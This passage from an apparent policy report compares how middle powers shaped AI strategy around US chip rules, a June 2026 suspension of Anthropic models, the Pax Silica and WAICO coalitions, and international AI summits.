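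Canada has said more about whom it does not want to depend on than about how fast AI will advance. At Davos in January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Canada was working on AI with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant powers and giant cloud companies. Two months earlier, the government had warned in a white paper that another country might claim legal control over data stored in Canada. US law allows authorities to demand data from US-based companies even when the data is stored abroad.

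In 2024 Canada committed about C$2 billion to domestic computing, including public supercomputers and a fund to help firms pay for capacity. The government has also backed Cohere, the country's best-known model developer. In December 2025 it held the first meeting of a digital partnership with the EU (Government of Canada, *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership*, 2025). In June 2026 The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* named 21 of the coalition's 24 members, and Canada was not among those named.

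Distrust of Washington fits Canada's choice of partners well, but it does not explain the original computing plan, which came from the April 2024 budget, before Trump returned to office. Chatham House attributes the plan to the high cost and scarcity of domestic computing capacity. Without a dated official statement of what Canada expects from AI, it is hard to test whether expectations shaped its choices. The Privy Council Office did co-host an exercise on AI and national security in 2025, so officials have at least considered extreme outcomes.

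### India

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that AI was "writing the code for humanity in this century". That implies a large impact but allows a long time for it. In practice, Indian policy concentrates on adoption. Chatham House describes the policy's aims as better healthcare, farming and services in India's many languages, building on public digital systems such as the Aadhaar identity scheme. The government's main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, began in 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years, much of it for subsidised computing. That is modest for a country of 1.4 billion people, and it fits an expectation of useful, gradual change much better than one of a decisive breakthrough.

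India's entry into Pax Silica is the clearest case of a choice driven by something other than AI forecasts. India was not among the founders in December 2025. It signed on 20 February 2026, after relations with Washington had recovered from a quarrel over tariffs and India's purchases of Russian oil, as Fortune (2026) reported. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) also presents the signing as a sign that the two countries had reset ties. There is no indication that Indian officials changed their minds about AI in those ten weeks.

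India's adoption strategy gives it some reason to be a member, because India plans to use AI everywhere and needs chips to do so, and membership may help it get them. But India would need those chips whether it expected AGI in 2030 or never.

### The cases compared

| Government | Clearest official expectation | Main choice | Do they fit? | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | AI agents running half of government by 2028; leaders reportedly expect AGI soon | Exclusive AI partnership with the US; $30 billion first phase of Stargate UAE | Yes | Wealth, energy and the need to replace oil |
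| UK | A tipping point to self-improving AI may be near | US partnership, plus heavy spending on testing | Yes for testing; the partnership came first | Existing alliance |
| EU | AI approaching human reasoning in 2026 | €20 billion for gigafactories; sovereignty package; Pax Silica | Poorly | Trade relations and divisions between members |
| France | AI matters greatly, but AGI is a distraction, according to its leading developer | €109 billion of planned investment; resisted Pax Silica | Mostly | Distrust of Washington |
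| South Korea | A day's delay costs a generation | $75 billion; domestic models at 95% of the frontier; Pax Silica | Yes, if AI is fast but not decisive | Industrial policy and lobbying |
| India | AI will shape the century | Adoption; $1.25 billion programme; Pax Silica | Yes, loosely | Repaired relations with Washington |
| Canada | No dated forecast; fear of dependence | C$2 billion for computing; partnership with the EU | Cannot tell | Distrust of Washington and the cost of computing |

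Governments with similar expectations have chosen differently. Emirati and South Korean leaders both treat delay as dangerous, but the UAE rents American technology while South Korea pays for its own models. South Korea has chipmakers, engineers and several developers, whereas the UAE has cash and electricity. In the 2024 Global AI Index, which Chatham House reproduces, South Korea ranks sixth and the UAE 20th. The two countries' existing capabilities therefore explain this difference better than their forecasts do. Capability isn't the whole explanation, though, because Britain ranks fourth and still leans heavily on American companies.

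Britain and the UAE also differ in their views on control of AI, as the dominance and extinction doctrines do. Both countries have alarming or exciting evidence about AI's near future, and both have sided with the United States. But Burnham fears losing control of AI, which leads Britain to pursue testing and treaties. Sheikh Mohammed wants to hand AI much of the government's work, so the UAE is deploying it rapidly.

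Governments with different expectations have also made the same choice. The UAE, Britain, the EU, South Korea and India have all joined Pax Silica, although one expects AI to take over government work within two years, another fears self-improving machines and a third mainly wants better public services. Governments with all these views can sign the declaration because it is non-binding, so choices that require more sacrifice are more informative. Only the UAE gave up a rival supplier's technology on a large scale, and it is also the only one of the six whose leaders are reputed to believe that AGI is imminent, though this reputation is thinly documented.

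One case is not enough to show that this belief mattered. Saudi Arabia has similar wealth and energy but has kept Huawei and other Chinese companies closely involved in its AI plans. The belief would look less important if Saudi leaders turned out to expect AGI as soon as Sheikh Tahnoun reportedly does, and more important if they expected it much later.

### Leicht's awareness gap

Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that most middle powers underestimate how fast AI is improving and how much change it will bring, so they do not negotiate for chips, models and data centres while they still can. Leicht considers the British uniquely aware of AI's pace and effects, and describes the UAE as the only middle power that had achieved a major success in AI diplomacy at least somewhat publicly.

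Leicht's main evidence is that governments with a great deal to lose, such as India's, reacted very little when the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers for access to AI chips in early 2025. The UAE, by contrast, saw that money and energy were its advantages and negotiated a large deal that the tiers would have ruled out. According to Leicht, that deal was the immediate reason the Trump administration dropped the tiers.

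Leicht sees three dangers if the gap persists. China could wait until countries are desperate, then offer them infrastructure in return for lasting dependence. Countries with no stake in AI might try to slow it down by restricting exports of chipmaking machines or regulating heavily. And countries could lose jobs to AI without gaining enough from it to pay for welfare, since they cannot easily tax American developers.

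The six cases partly support this. Washington and American companies did give unusual access to the two governments that Leicht considers best informed. Negele and colleagues found that Britain had obtained wide access to test American models, and the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year under its deal. Negele and colleagues also found that continental European governments were less well equipped than Britain to follow frontier AI. Their agreement with Leicht is not fully independent, since they thank him for comments on their report.

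But other explanations work nearly as well. Britain is a close US intelligence ally and DeepMind's research base. Few governments could match the UAE's money and spare energy, however well they understood AI. Silence about the chip tiers is also weak evidence of ignorance. Britain, South Korea, Canada and France were in the top tier, so they had little to protest, and others may have complained privately.

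Europe is the awkward case for Leicht's theory, because von der Leyen expressed a shorter timeline than almost any other head of a government institution, yet the EU behaved much as he would expect of an unaware power. Awareness at the top was evidently not enough, since the Commission had to work within a budget agreed years earlier and win over 27 governments that wanted different things from Washington. Leicht allows for this when he advises judging middle powers by their deeds rather than their announcements. But if analysts infer awareness from deeds, the theory is hard to refute, because they can take any weak policy as proof that the government did not understand.

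South Korea's officials have not shown that they expect AGI soon, but they secured a large supply of Nvidia processors and joined Pax Silica at its founding. Because the country makes memory chips that every AI company needs, it has strong bargaining power even if it misjudges when AGI will arrive.

Awareness may also lead a country to concede more. Suppose a government values guaranteed access to American AI at 100 if AI proves transformative during the contract, and at 20 if it does not. If *q* is the probability of transformative AI, access is worth 100*q* + 20(1 − *q*), or 20 + 80*q*. A government that puts *q* at 10% will concede at most 28, and one that puts *q* at 50% will concede up to 60. If Washington asks for 40, only the second government will accept. But if Washington knows what that government believes, it can ask for 55.

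Leicht's own argument implies this, since he tells American readers that better-informed allies would be keener to import from the United States. The UAE gained a lot, but it also lost Chinese suppliers, spent heavily on American data centres and perhaps drew Iran's attention. Whether it bargained well depends on how AI turns out. In the example, the alarmed government has paid 55 for something worth 20 if AI proves ordinary, while the sceptical government has saved 40 but lost 100 if AI proves transformative.

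The main reply to Leicht is that a minister should be careful with forecasts from people who are selling something. Leicht reports that visits by the heads of AI companies have made many European policymakers warier, because they suspect that business interests lie behind the claims. The suspicion is reasonable, and the open letter to von der Leyen made the same point. Some analysts also regard the AI investment boom as a bubble. A country that committed billions to data centres based on a chief executive's timeline could waste the money.

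But a government that distrusts the industry still has to decide how much to discount its claims. In the example, access at a price of 40 is worth buying if *q* is above 25%, so a minister who heard an executive claim 60% and cut it in half would still buy. Todd also found that the company heads' recent forecasts have been nearly right. And LEAP's experts, most of whom don't sell AI models, think AI will probably be at least as important as electricity by 2040. Their forecast is enough to justify preparation even for a government that ignores Silicon Valley entirely.

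A government can also assess the industry's forecasts itself. Britain's first £100 million for its institute was less than half a per cent of the cost of Stargate UAE's first phase, and it bought a source of advice that does not depend on selling models. South Korea's staged competition lets officials test what its companies can do before paying for more. A government has a much weaker case for caution if it doubts the industry's forecasts but employs hardly anyone who could assess them. Negele and colleagues found that Germany had made no concerted effort to recruit leading AI scientists into government, and that many of the best qualified worked in Silicon Valley or for foreign institutes. In February 2026 the European Commission invited companies and researchers to join an expert forum on frontier AI, whose first task was to map what Europe was already doing.

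## How governments reacted when access to AI changed

Governments differ in wealth, energy and alliances as well as in what they expect from AI, so any of these could explain why they act differently. Comparing the same governments before and after a sudden change in their access to AI controls for most of those differences. The US government rationed AI chips in January 2025 and cut foreigners off from two leading models in June 2026. By August 2026 it was drafting a demand that its partners stay out of China's AI organisation.

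### The chip tiers of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy hardly any. The remaining 120 or so, among them India, the UAE, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, each had a default limit equivalent to about 50,000 advanced processors through 2027. A government could double its limit by signing a security agreement with Washington, and companies that passed American security checks had separate, larger allowances.

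The tiers split the European Union, with ten member states at the top and seventeen in the middle, and two European commissioners objected the same day. Most middle-tier governments said little in public, which Leicht takes as a sign that they underestimated AI. But even a government that expected AGI by 2027 had good reason to wait. A departing administration had issued the rule, and companies had four months before they had to comply, so the new president had time to change it. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the framework.

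The UAE, whose plans far exceeded the default limit, bargained instead. In March 2025 Sheikh Tahnoun visited Washington, and the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Two days after the Commerce Department abandoned the tiers, the two governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus. Their deal allowed the UAE up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, whereas the default limit would have allowed 50,000 over almost three years. The tiers made a deal more urgent but did not change the UAE's strategy of courting Washington. G42 had already spent more than a year cutting its ties to Chinese technology when the tiers were introduced.

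### The June 2026 cut-off

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around the start of June | Anthropic extends Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries |
| 12 June | Washington orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 25 June | Thirty-five governments sign the American AI Opportunity Statement |
| 26 June | Washington lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits its release of GPT-5.6 |
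| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| July | China launches WAICO with 29 founding members |
| 14 August | Reuters reports a draft letter telling partners to choose sides |
| 15 November | The United States and nine partners sign the San Francisco Declaration |

Washington withdrew the strongest American model less than two weeks after it had been promised to the fifteen countries, as Winter-Levy and colleagues point out. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own staff. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

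The government did not explain the security concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but foreign governments had no official public explanation to compare with its account.

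Washington attached conditions when it restored access. In a letter quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models, so Washington kept a say in those releases. It had also cleared some "trusted" American organisations to use Mythos 5 four days before it lifted the controls on foreigners, so a foreign ministry could reasonably conclude that it would have to wait longer than some American organisations next time as well.

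The restriction on OpenAI was looser. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that customers needed clearance from the US government to use GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, as a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it planned a general release within weeks. The limit applied to Americans as well as foreigners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still complained about "the government picking the customers".

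### What governments said, and what they changed

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported panic among politicians who had long feared that Washington had a "kill switch" for American AI. Carney, visiting Ireland two days after the order, was calmer. According to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), he said that nobody had done anything wrong, that this could happen to countries that relied too heavily on a few models, and that failing to diversify would do damage. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported that the European Commission was assessing the effect on European users and had warned that the controls should not discriminate.

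The angriest statements came from people who did not run a government. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) names Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among the politicians who amplified calls for AI sovereignty. Attal was a presidential candidate, and Bardella and Wilders lead nationalist parties. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, stated in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the order was a further step towards normalising cut-offs of foreign services. Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, condemned Trump's decision in *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026) and demanded faster investment in computing and research.

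Most of these reactions were about dependence on a supplier. Renew Europe also argued that the order showed AI's strategic importance, which is a claim about impact. None of the reactions was based on a new estimate of when AGI will arrive.

It is harder to find policies that changed as a result. The measures that look most like a response came before the order. The Commission had presented its technological sovereignty package nine days earlier, and Carney had been warning against dependence since at least January. Renew Europe had already requested a parliamentary debate on sovereignty, which happened to fall the day after its statement. In November Britain put more money into testing models and cyber defence, but neither makes the country less dependent on American companies.

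The order did not lead many members to leave Pax Silica either. The National reported 24 members in late June, and ITIF counted 25 signatories in August. These totals are not strictly comparable because analysts count differently. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, for example, lists 24 countries and adds the EU and Taiwan separately. But a large departure would have shown up in any of these counts.

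Two qualifications apply. A government that decided in June to build its own computing capacity would probably not have passed a budget for it by December, let alone opened a data centre. The ban also lasted only 18 days, so a cabinet that had begun to plan a costly response could drop it once access returned.

### Thirty-five signatures during the ban

Thirteen days after the order, while both Anthropic models were still off limits to foreigners, 35 governments signed the AI Opportunity Statement at a Pax Silica summit in Washington. This is the strongest evidence against the view that the order shattered trust. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the coalition, told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". A State Department representative, asked about the ban by The National, said that American technology dominance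 was compatible with protecting critical technologies. Helberg said that Washington was managing the release of its most advanced models carefully so that friends and partners were not attacked.

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026) committed its signatories to little. It supports light regulation, cooperation on energy, minerals and chips, and private investment across borders, but the signatories only "express our desire", "aim", "endeavor" and "intend" to do these things. It does not ban Chinese AI, give a date for AGI, or promise signatories access to American models, although a summit held during a cut-off was an obvious occasion to ask for that promise. Some governments may have received private assurances. Officials had probably settled most of the wording before 12 June, and refusing to sign at the last minute would have been a conspicuous insult.

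Governments that explained why they took part in Pax Silica gave ordinary reasons. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the purpose as economic security and stronger supply chains among like-minded countries (*Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"*, 2026). An Emirati official spoke of "unwavering commitment" and fifty years of partnership (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*, 2026). The UAE already depended heavily on American technology, so it would have had reason to say this even if the ban had alarmed it.

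The coalition's founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, describes AI as "a transformative force for our long-term prosperity" and the AI revolution as accelerating. It expresses a belief about AI's impact but gives no timeline.

### Kazakhstan and the demand to choose

When Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, the State Department celebrated it as the coalition's first Central Asian member. Kazakhstan then helped found WAICO, and by mid-August it was the only country known to have joined both groups, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition* (2026).

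The State Department addressed its draft letter to all 35 signatories of the June statement, including those outside Pax Silica. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the department wrote. It argued that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was a commitment that a country could not combine with membership of initiatives whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The draft did not mention China by name, but Reuters described the purpose as starving China of the resources it needs to build the most sophisticated AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, observes that the letter was an attempt to make up for Pax Silica being non-binding.

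The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send it or whether officials would change it first. As of early December, no one had publicly confirmed that it was sent. But the State Department made the same demand openly in October, so partners knew what Washington wanted even if they never received a letter.

WAICO and Pax Silica had hardly any members in common before Reuters reported the draft. Only one of WAICO's 29 founders was a known member of Pax Silica. American officials may have privately warned countries earlier, but existing ties more likely explain the lack of overlap. Russia was never going to join an American coalition, and Japan had no reason to want a founding seat in a Chinese one. The demand matters mainly to countries that both sides would accept.

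Kazakhstan had not given way by late October, when Fortune still described it as a member of both groups. "We don't want this binary choice," said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, who also called the country's position "very precarious". In July, Xi had met Kazakhstan's president to expand cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's global infrastructure programme. The US State Department had announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a fund for the whole coalition, less than a tenth of the Chinese direct investment that Kazakhstan alone received in 2025. The private investment deal involving Nvidia is potentially far larger than the fund, and gives Kazakhstan a much stronger reason to stay on good terms with the United States.

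On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the signatories proposed working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security. They also addressed economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers, again without naming China.

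Kazakhstan did not sign, but that is weak evidence that it was being punished. The State Department called the event a "founders retreat", although India and the UAE had joined the coalition after its launch. Neither the European Commission nor any EU government signed, even though Germany, the Netherlands and several others belong to the coalition. Either European reluctance after June or a short guest list would explain their absence.

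Governments may also have to leave projects because of domestic opposition unrelated to either superpower. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports mass protests in the Philippines, a Pax Silica member, against a planned technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

Switching to Chinese suppliers would not remove the risk of a cut-off. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some of China's leading models. A country could keep running any open model it had already downloaded, but that model would become outdated. The possibility of such limits makes a second supplier more valuable as insurance against the first, but also less reliable than it seemed when Chinese companies were giving away their best models.

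### Did Leicht change his advice?

Leicht is a useful case because he explains his reasons in more detail than governments do. In an undated essay on importing AI, he argued that middle powers should not try to build frontier models, because the United States and China outmatch them in money, energy, chips and talent. He advised middle powers to offer developers data centres in return for long-term access to the best models. He treated a complete cut-off as a remote possibility, so he very probably wrote the essay before June.

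Leicht described three increasingly serious risks of importing AI: an exporter might raise prices, restrict supply, or cut off access entirely. Because countries cannot stockpile AI services as they do oil, he recommended using several suppliers and having some domestic computing capacity. To guard against a complete cut-off, he suggested secure data centres for national security work and a smaller allied developer, such as Mistral, as a fallback. He expected a cut-off to destroy the exporting country's international credibility for a long time. The 35 signatures in June suggest that he overstated the damage, although he had in mind a longer and more hostile cut-off than the 18-day interruption.

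On 19 June, a week after the order, Leicht took the idea of building much more seriously. He described a joint frontier project among allied democracies as the only sure protection if frontier models prove as valuable as he fears and the Americans are as volatile as some people suspect, "especially after the Fable incident". But he still preferred that the allies supply American companies with data centres and components in exchange for access, and he doubted that any treasury would pay for a joint project.

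Leicht therefore changed his advice only partly, making the joint project a fallback in case bargaining fails. The order may not explain all of that change. His essay was mostly about countries building alone, while the project would pool the resources of many. He had also published his $500 billion estimate shortly before he spoke, perhaps before the order. His stated reason combines a belief about the value of frontier AI with a loss of trust in its supplier, and he does not say which changed his advice.

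The loss of trust also makes the joint project harder. Leicht guesses that it would need about three million advanced Nvidia chips, and American coding agents to help write its software. Officials who withdrew Fable because someone might get around its safeguards have little reason to help foreigners build an equivalent that Washington could not control. After the 1946 Act, Britain could at least build on what its scientists already knew.

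The June ban was also an early test of Leicht's proposal that governments sign contracts with AI companies rather than with Washington. He reasons that a company with billions invested abroad will lobby against a ban. Anthropic objected publicly and complied the same day. Its objections may have helped end the ban within three weeks, but no contract with a customer could have kept the models running in the meantime.

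### Timing, importance or trust

| Event | News about AI's timing | News about AI's importance | News about the supplier | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tiers, January 2025 | Almost none | Washington thinks AI chips worth rationing | Access depends on a country's rank | European objections; the UAE bargains; most others wait |
| Anthropic order, June 2026 | A model that alarms officials already exists | Washington treats a commercial model as a security risk | Allies can lose access overnight | Loud complaints about dependence; few visible changes of policy |
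| Draft letter, August 2026 | None | Washington thinks the contest worth straining partnerships | Membership may require exclusivity | Kazakhstan stays in both groups at least until late October |

Statements by governments and politicians in June point mainly to lower trust, but distrust is also the safest thing for a politician to express. A prime minister needs no technical evidence to say that a foreign power has proved unreliable, but would have to defend the date if they announced that AGI will arrive in three years. Officials may have revised their timelines in private and spoken publicly only about dependence.

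The order could have changed all three beliefs at once. It showed that Washington considered one model too dangerous for foreigners to use, which gave ministers who had thought of AI as office software a reason to expect more from it, and to expect it sooner, since the model was already on sale. Allies got no warning, which could also have lowered their trust in Washington. As in the worked calculation, greater alarm about AI can pull a government towards a powerful patron while distrust pushes it away. If a government's policy stayed the same after June, its beliefs may not have changed, or they may have changed a lot in ways that offset each other.

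Comparing the order with the chip tiers does not solve the problem, because too much else differed. The tiers limited future purchases and gave companies four months to prepare, whereas the order switched off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. AI had also improved a great deal in the 17 months between them, and several governments had quarrelled with Washington over tariffs. Any of these differences could explain why the order drew a louder reaction.

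A better comparison is between the fifteen countries that had just gained access to Mythos and similar countries outside the group. Every government learned the same things about AI on 12 June, but only those fifteen lost access they had specifically been given. If they later spent more on independence than the others, the loss itself would probably be the cause. If both groups reacted equally, a shared change of mind about AI or about Washington would be a more likely cause.

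Even this test would be weak. Anthropic did not choose the countries at random, and those closest to the United States may be the slowest to turn away from it. Fifteen countries is also a very small sample. Suppose nine of the fifteen increased their spending on independence, compared with six of fifteen similar governments. The difference would be 20 percentage points, but the margin of error would be about 35 points either way, so the two groups might not differ at all.

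## Whether diverging expectations block common agendas

Governments have met repeatedly since 2023 to discuss AI, but they have not agreed on any binding limit on its development. One explanation is that they expect different things from AI. On this view, governments that expect superintelligence soon want limits on frontier development, those that expect an ordinary technology want adoption and investment, and neither group cares enough about the other's agenda to form a shared one.

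Under this explanation, a government's expectations determine what it asks for, and differences between these requests prevent agreement. If both claims are true, governments with similar expectations should usually sign the same documents, alarmed and calm governments should split over whether to sign, and international agendas should become stricter as forecasters expect transformative AI sooner.

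### From Bletchley to Geneva

| Meeting | Main agenda | Who agreed | Who held back, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks from frontier models | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | China stayed out of a narrower agreement on testing models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration; 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement | China attended the ministers' session but did not sign |
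| Paris, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China, India and France | The US objected to heavy regulation; Britain wanted more on governance and national security |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, skills, growth and trustworthy AI | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and Britain | The US signed but rejected global governance of AI |
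| UN dialogue in Geneva, July 2026 | AI governance, open to all UN members | A discussion, with no declaration to sign | – |

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, organised the Bletchley summit to discuss AI that some scientists thought could threaten humanity's existence. Quartz reported that he hailed the summit's declaration, as well as a deal to vet companies' models before release and a plan for an expert panel like the UN's on climate change. The declaration's signatories, including India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia along with the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They probably did not all expect superintelligence soon, but they could sign together because the declaration required very little of them.

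Fewer governments joined the next steps, and rivals that had publicly agreed AI could be catastrophic were still not willing to test models together. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes. China did not join them, although it had signed the Bletchley warning six months earlier.

The Paris summit offers the best evidence that expectations divide governments. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration because it wanted less governance, and its vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain also refused, but it wanted more governance, complaining that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security well enough.

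However, a year later Britain signed the New Delhi text, which was no firmer on national security. At all four summits, Britain made the same decision as the United States on whether to sign. The British government denied following the United States in Paris, and four summits are too few to establish why Britain signed or refused, but its alliance with the United States explains its record at least as well as its view of AI does.

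A change of government best explains the American record on AI summit declarations, and there is no need to assume that the United States also revised its forecast of AGI. The Biden administration signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul, and the Trump administration refused to sign in Paris three weeks after taking office. It then signed in New Delhi, where the commitments were voluntary and the hosts emphasised access and growth.

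The agendas also moved in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France held an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit, and each gave more attention than the last to investment and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that AGI timelines shortened over roughly the same period in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. If shorter timelines reliably led to demands for limits, the summits should have become at least a little stricter, although governments may have ignored the experts.

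The Geneva meeting on 6–7 July 2026 was the first for all UN members dedicated to AI governance. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that the meeting drew over 1,500 contributions. Safety was the top concern for most participants from outside government, but governments themselves cared most about capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a global fund for capacity building.

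That fits the theory if most governments expect AI to be an ordinary technology. But a government with hardly any AI chips would ask for help getting them whatever it expected of AI, and one that thought AI would decide its future might ask more urgently.

### Competing invitations

WAICO's founders also combined safety with access. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that their agreement commits the organisation to promoting AI's "healthy and orderly development" for all humanity. Xi's concrete promises were mostly about access. He offered 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. Eight more countries joined soon after the 29 founders signed, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China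 Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

Graylin and colleagues describe a competitive and a complementary reading of WAICO. In the competitive reading, China wants to set standards and make countries dependent on it before the UN produces anything binding. In the complementary reading, WAICO's training and computing programmes add to what the proposed UN fund would provide. They judge that the competitive reading is right about China's intent and the complementary reading is right about the substance. A country can therefore join for the training even if it doesn't share China's expectations about AI or has none of its own.

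Britain's proposed Manchester Compact comes from a much more alarmed government. Burnham wants the G20 to agree it during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
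- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered other countries its expertise.

Burnham's expectations seem to have raised AI's place on his agenda. According to a Politico analysis reported in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), he admitted he had needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, and marvelled at how much more serious the issue had become during his four months in office. But he was already seeking an agreement before he issued his starkest warning. In September, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. Ten weeks later he said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according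 to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

India reached a similar list despite being much less alarmed about AI. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Modi called for a global compact based on human oversight, safety by design, transparency and strict limits on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He also wanted systems that affect life or safety to be auditable, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. Because India is focused on adopting AI, its officials have good reason to want reliable systems even if AI never becomes superintelligent.

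Modi and Burnham therefore want much the same rules despite expecting different things from AI. The main obstacle to Modi's version was the US government, which had rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI, as Deccan Herald noted. That objection concerns who governs AI, so an administration could hold it regardless of how soon it expected AGI.

India and Britain may agree on less than they appear to. None of Burnham's guardrails specifies when a developer must stop. If a company could not show that people would be able to control its next model, an alarmed government would probably want it to halt training, while a calm one might be satisfied with a warning label. Negotiators could agree on the guardrail and put off that argument until a company failed to meet the requirement.

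### Distrust and the price of acting alone

The rival explanations are easiest to test where governments share a concern but still fail to agree. American and Chinese officials both have reason to fear that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks. Yet the joint guardrails that Trump and Xi discussed in November remain vague.

In Shanghai in July, Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Most of all, they wanted Washington to remove Chinese firms from its sanctions, export-control and risk lists. Several also argued that restricting chips makes AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power cut back on testing. That argument suits companies that want more chips, but it could also be true. These complaints concern American conduct, so a new forecast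 of AGI would not resolve them.

Expectations still affected which proposals had a chance. Chinese regulators mostly used "safety" to mean control of information, and Graylin and colleagues thought proposals about AI escaping human control would gain little support. Joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse looked more promising. The Communist Party journal's warning of an "intelligence explosion" came four months later, so this may be changing.

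A government that fears losing investment or access to American AI may also avoid limits it privately favours. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that a developer who finds a European rule too burdensome can enlist the US administration against it, and that European governments fear retaliation. This would explain why the European Commission might hesitate to enforce strict rules even though its president expected AI to have human-like reasoning by 2026.

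Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) describes Britain's decision to seek an international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Fear of losing business to countries that do not regulate could help to explain this decision, since common rules would apply to Britain's competitors too. But ministers may simply think that a British law could do little about models trained in California. Either motive would lead to the same policy, even if the government were worried about AI.

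Conflicting interests explain much of the remaining disagreement. Governments without frontier developers would give up little domestic industry by limiting frontier training, while the United States and China could lose a strategic lead by limiting it. But governments without frontier developers also have the most to gain from cheap access to the resulting models. Two governments with the same forecast could want different rules because one sells AI and the other buys it.

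### When a halt would serve both rivals

Game theorists have tried to work out when two self-interested powers would agree to stop racing to build superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who favour racing: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

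They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, because a losing rival may attack first and the winner may lose control of its system. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, and should race only if it expects its rival to race.

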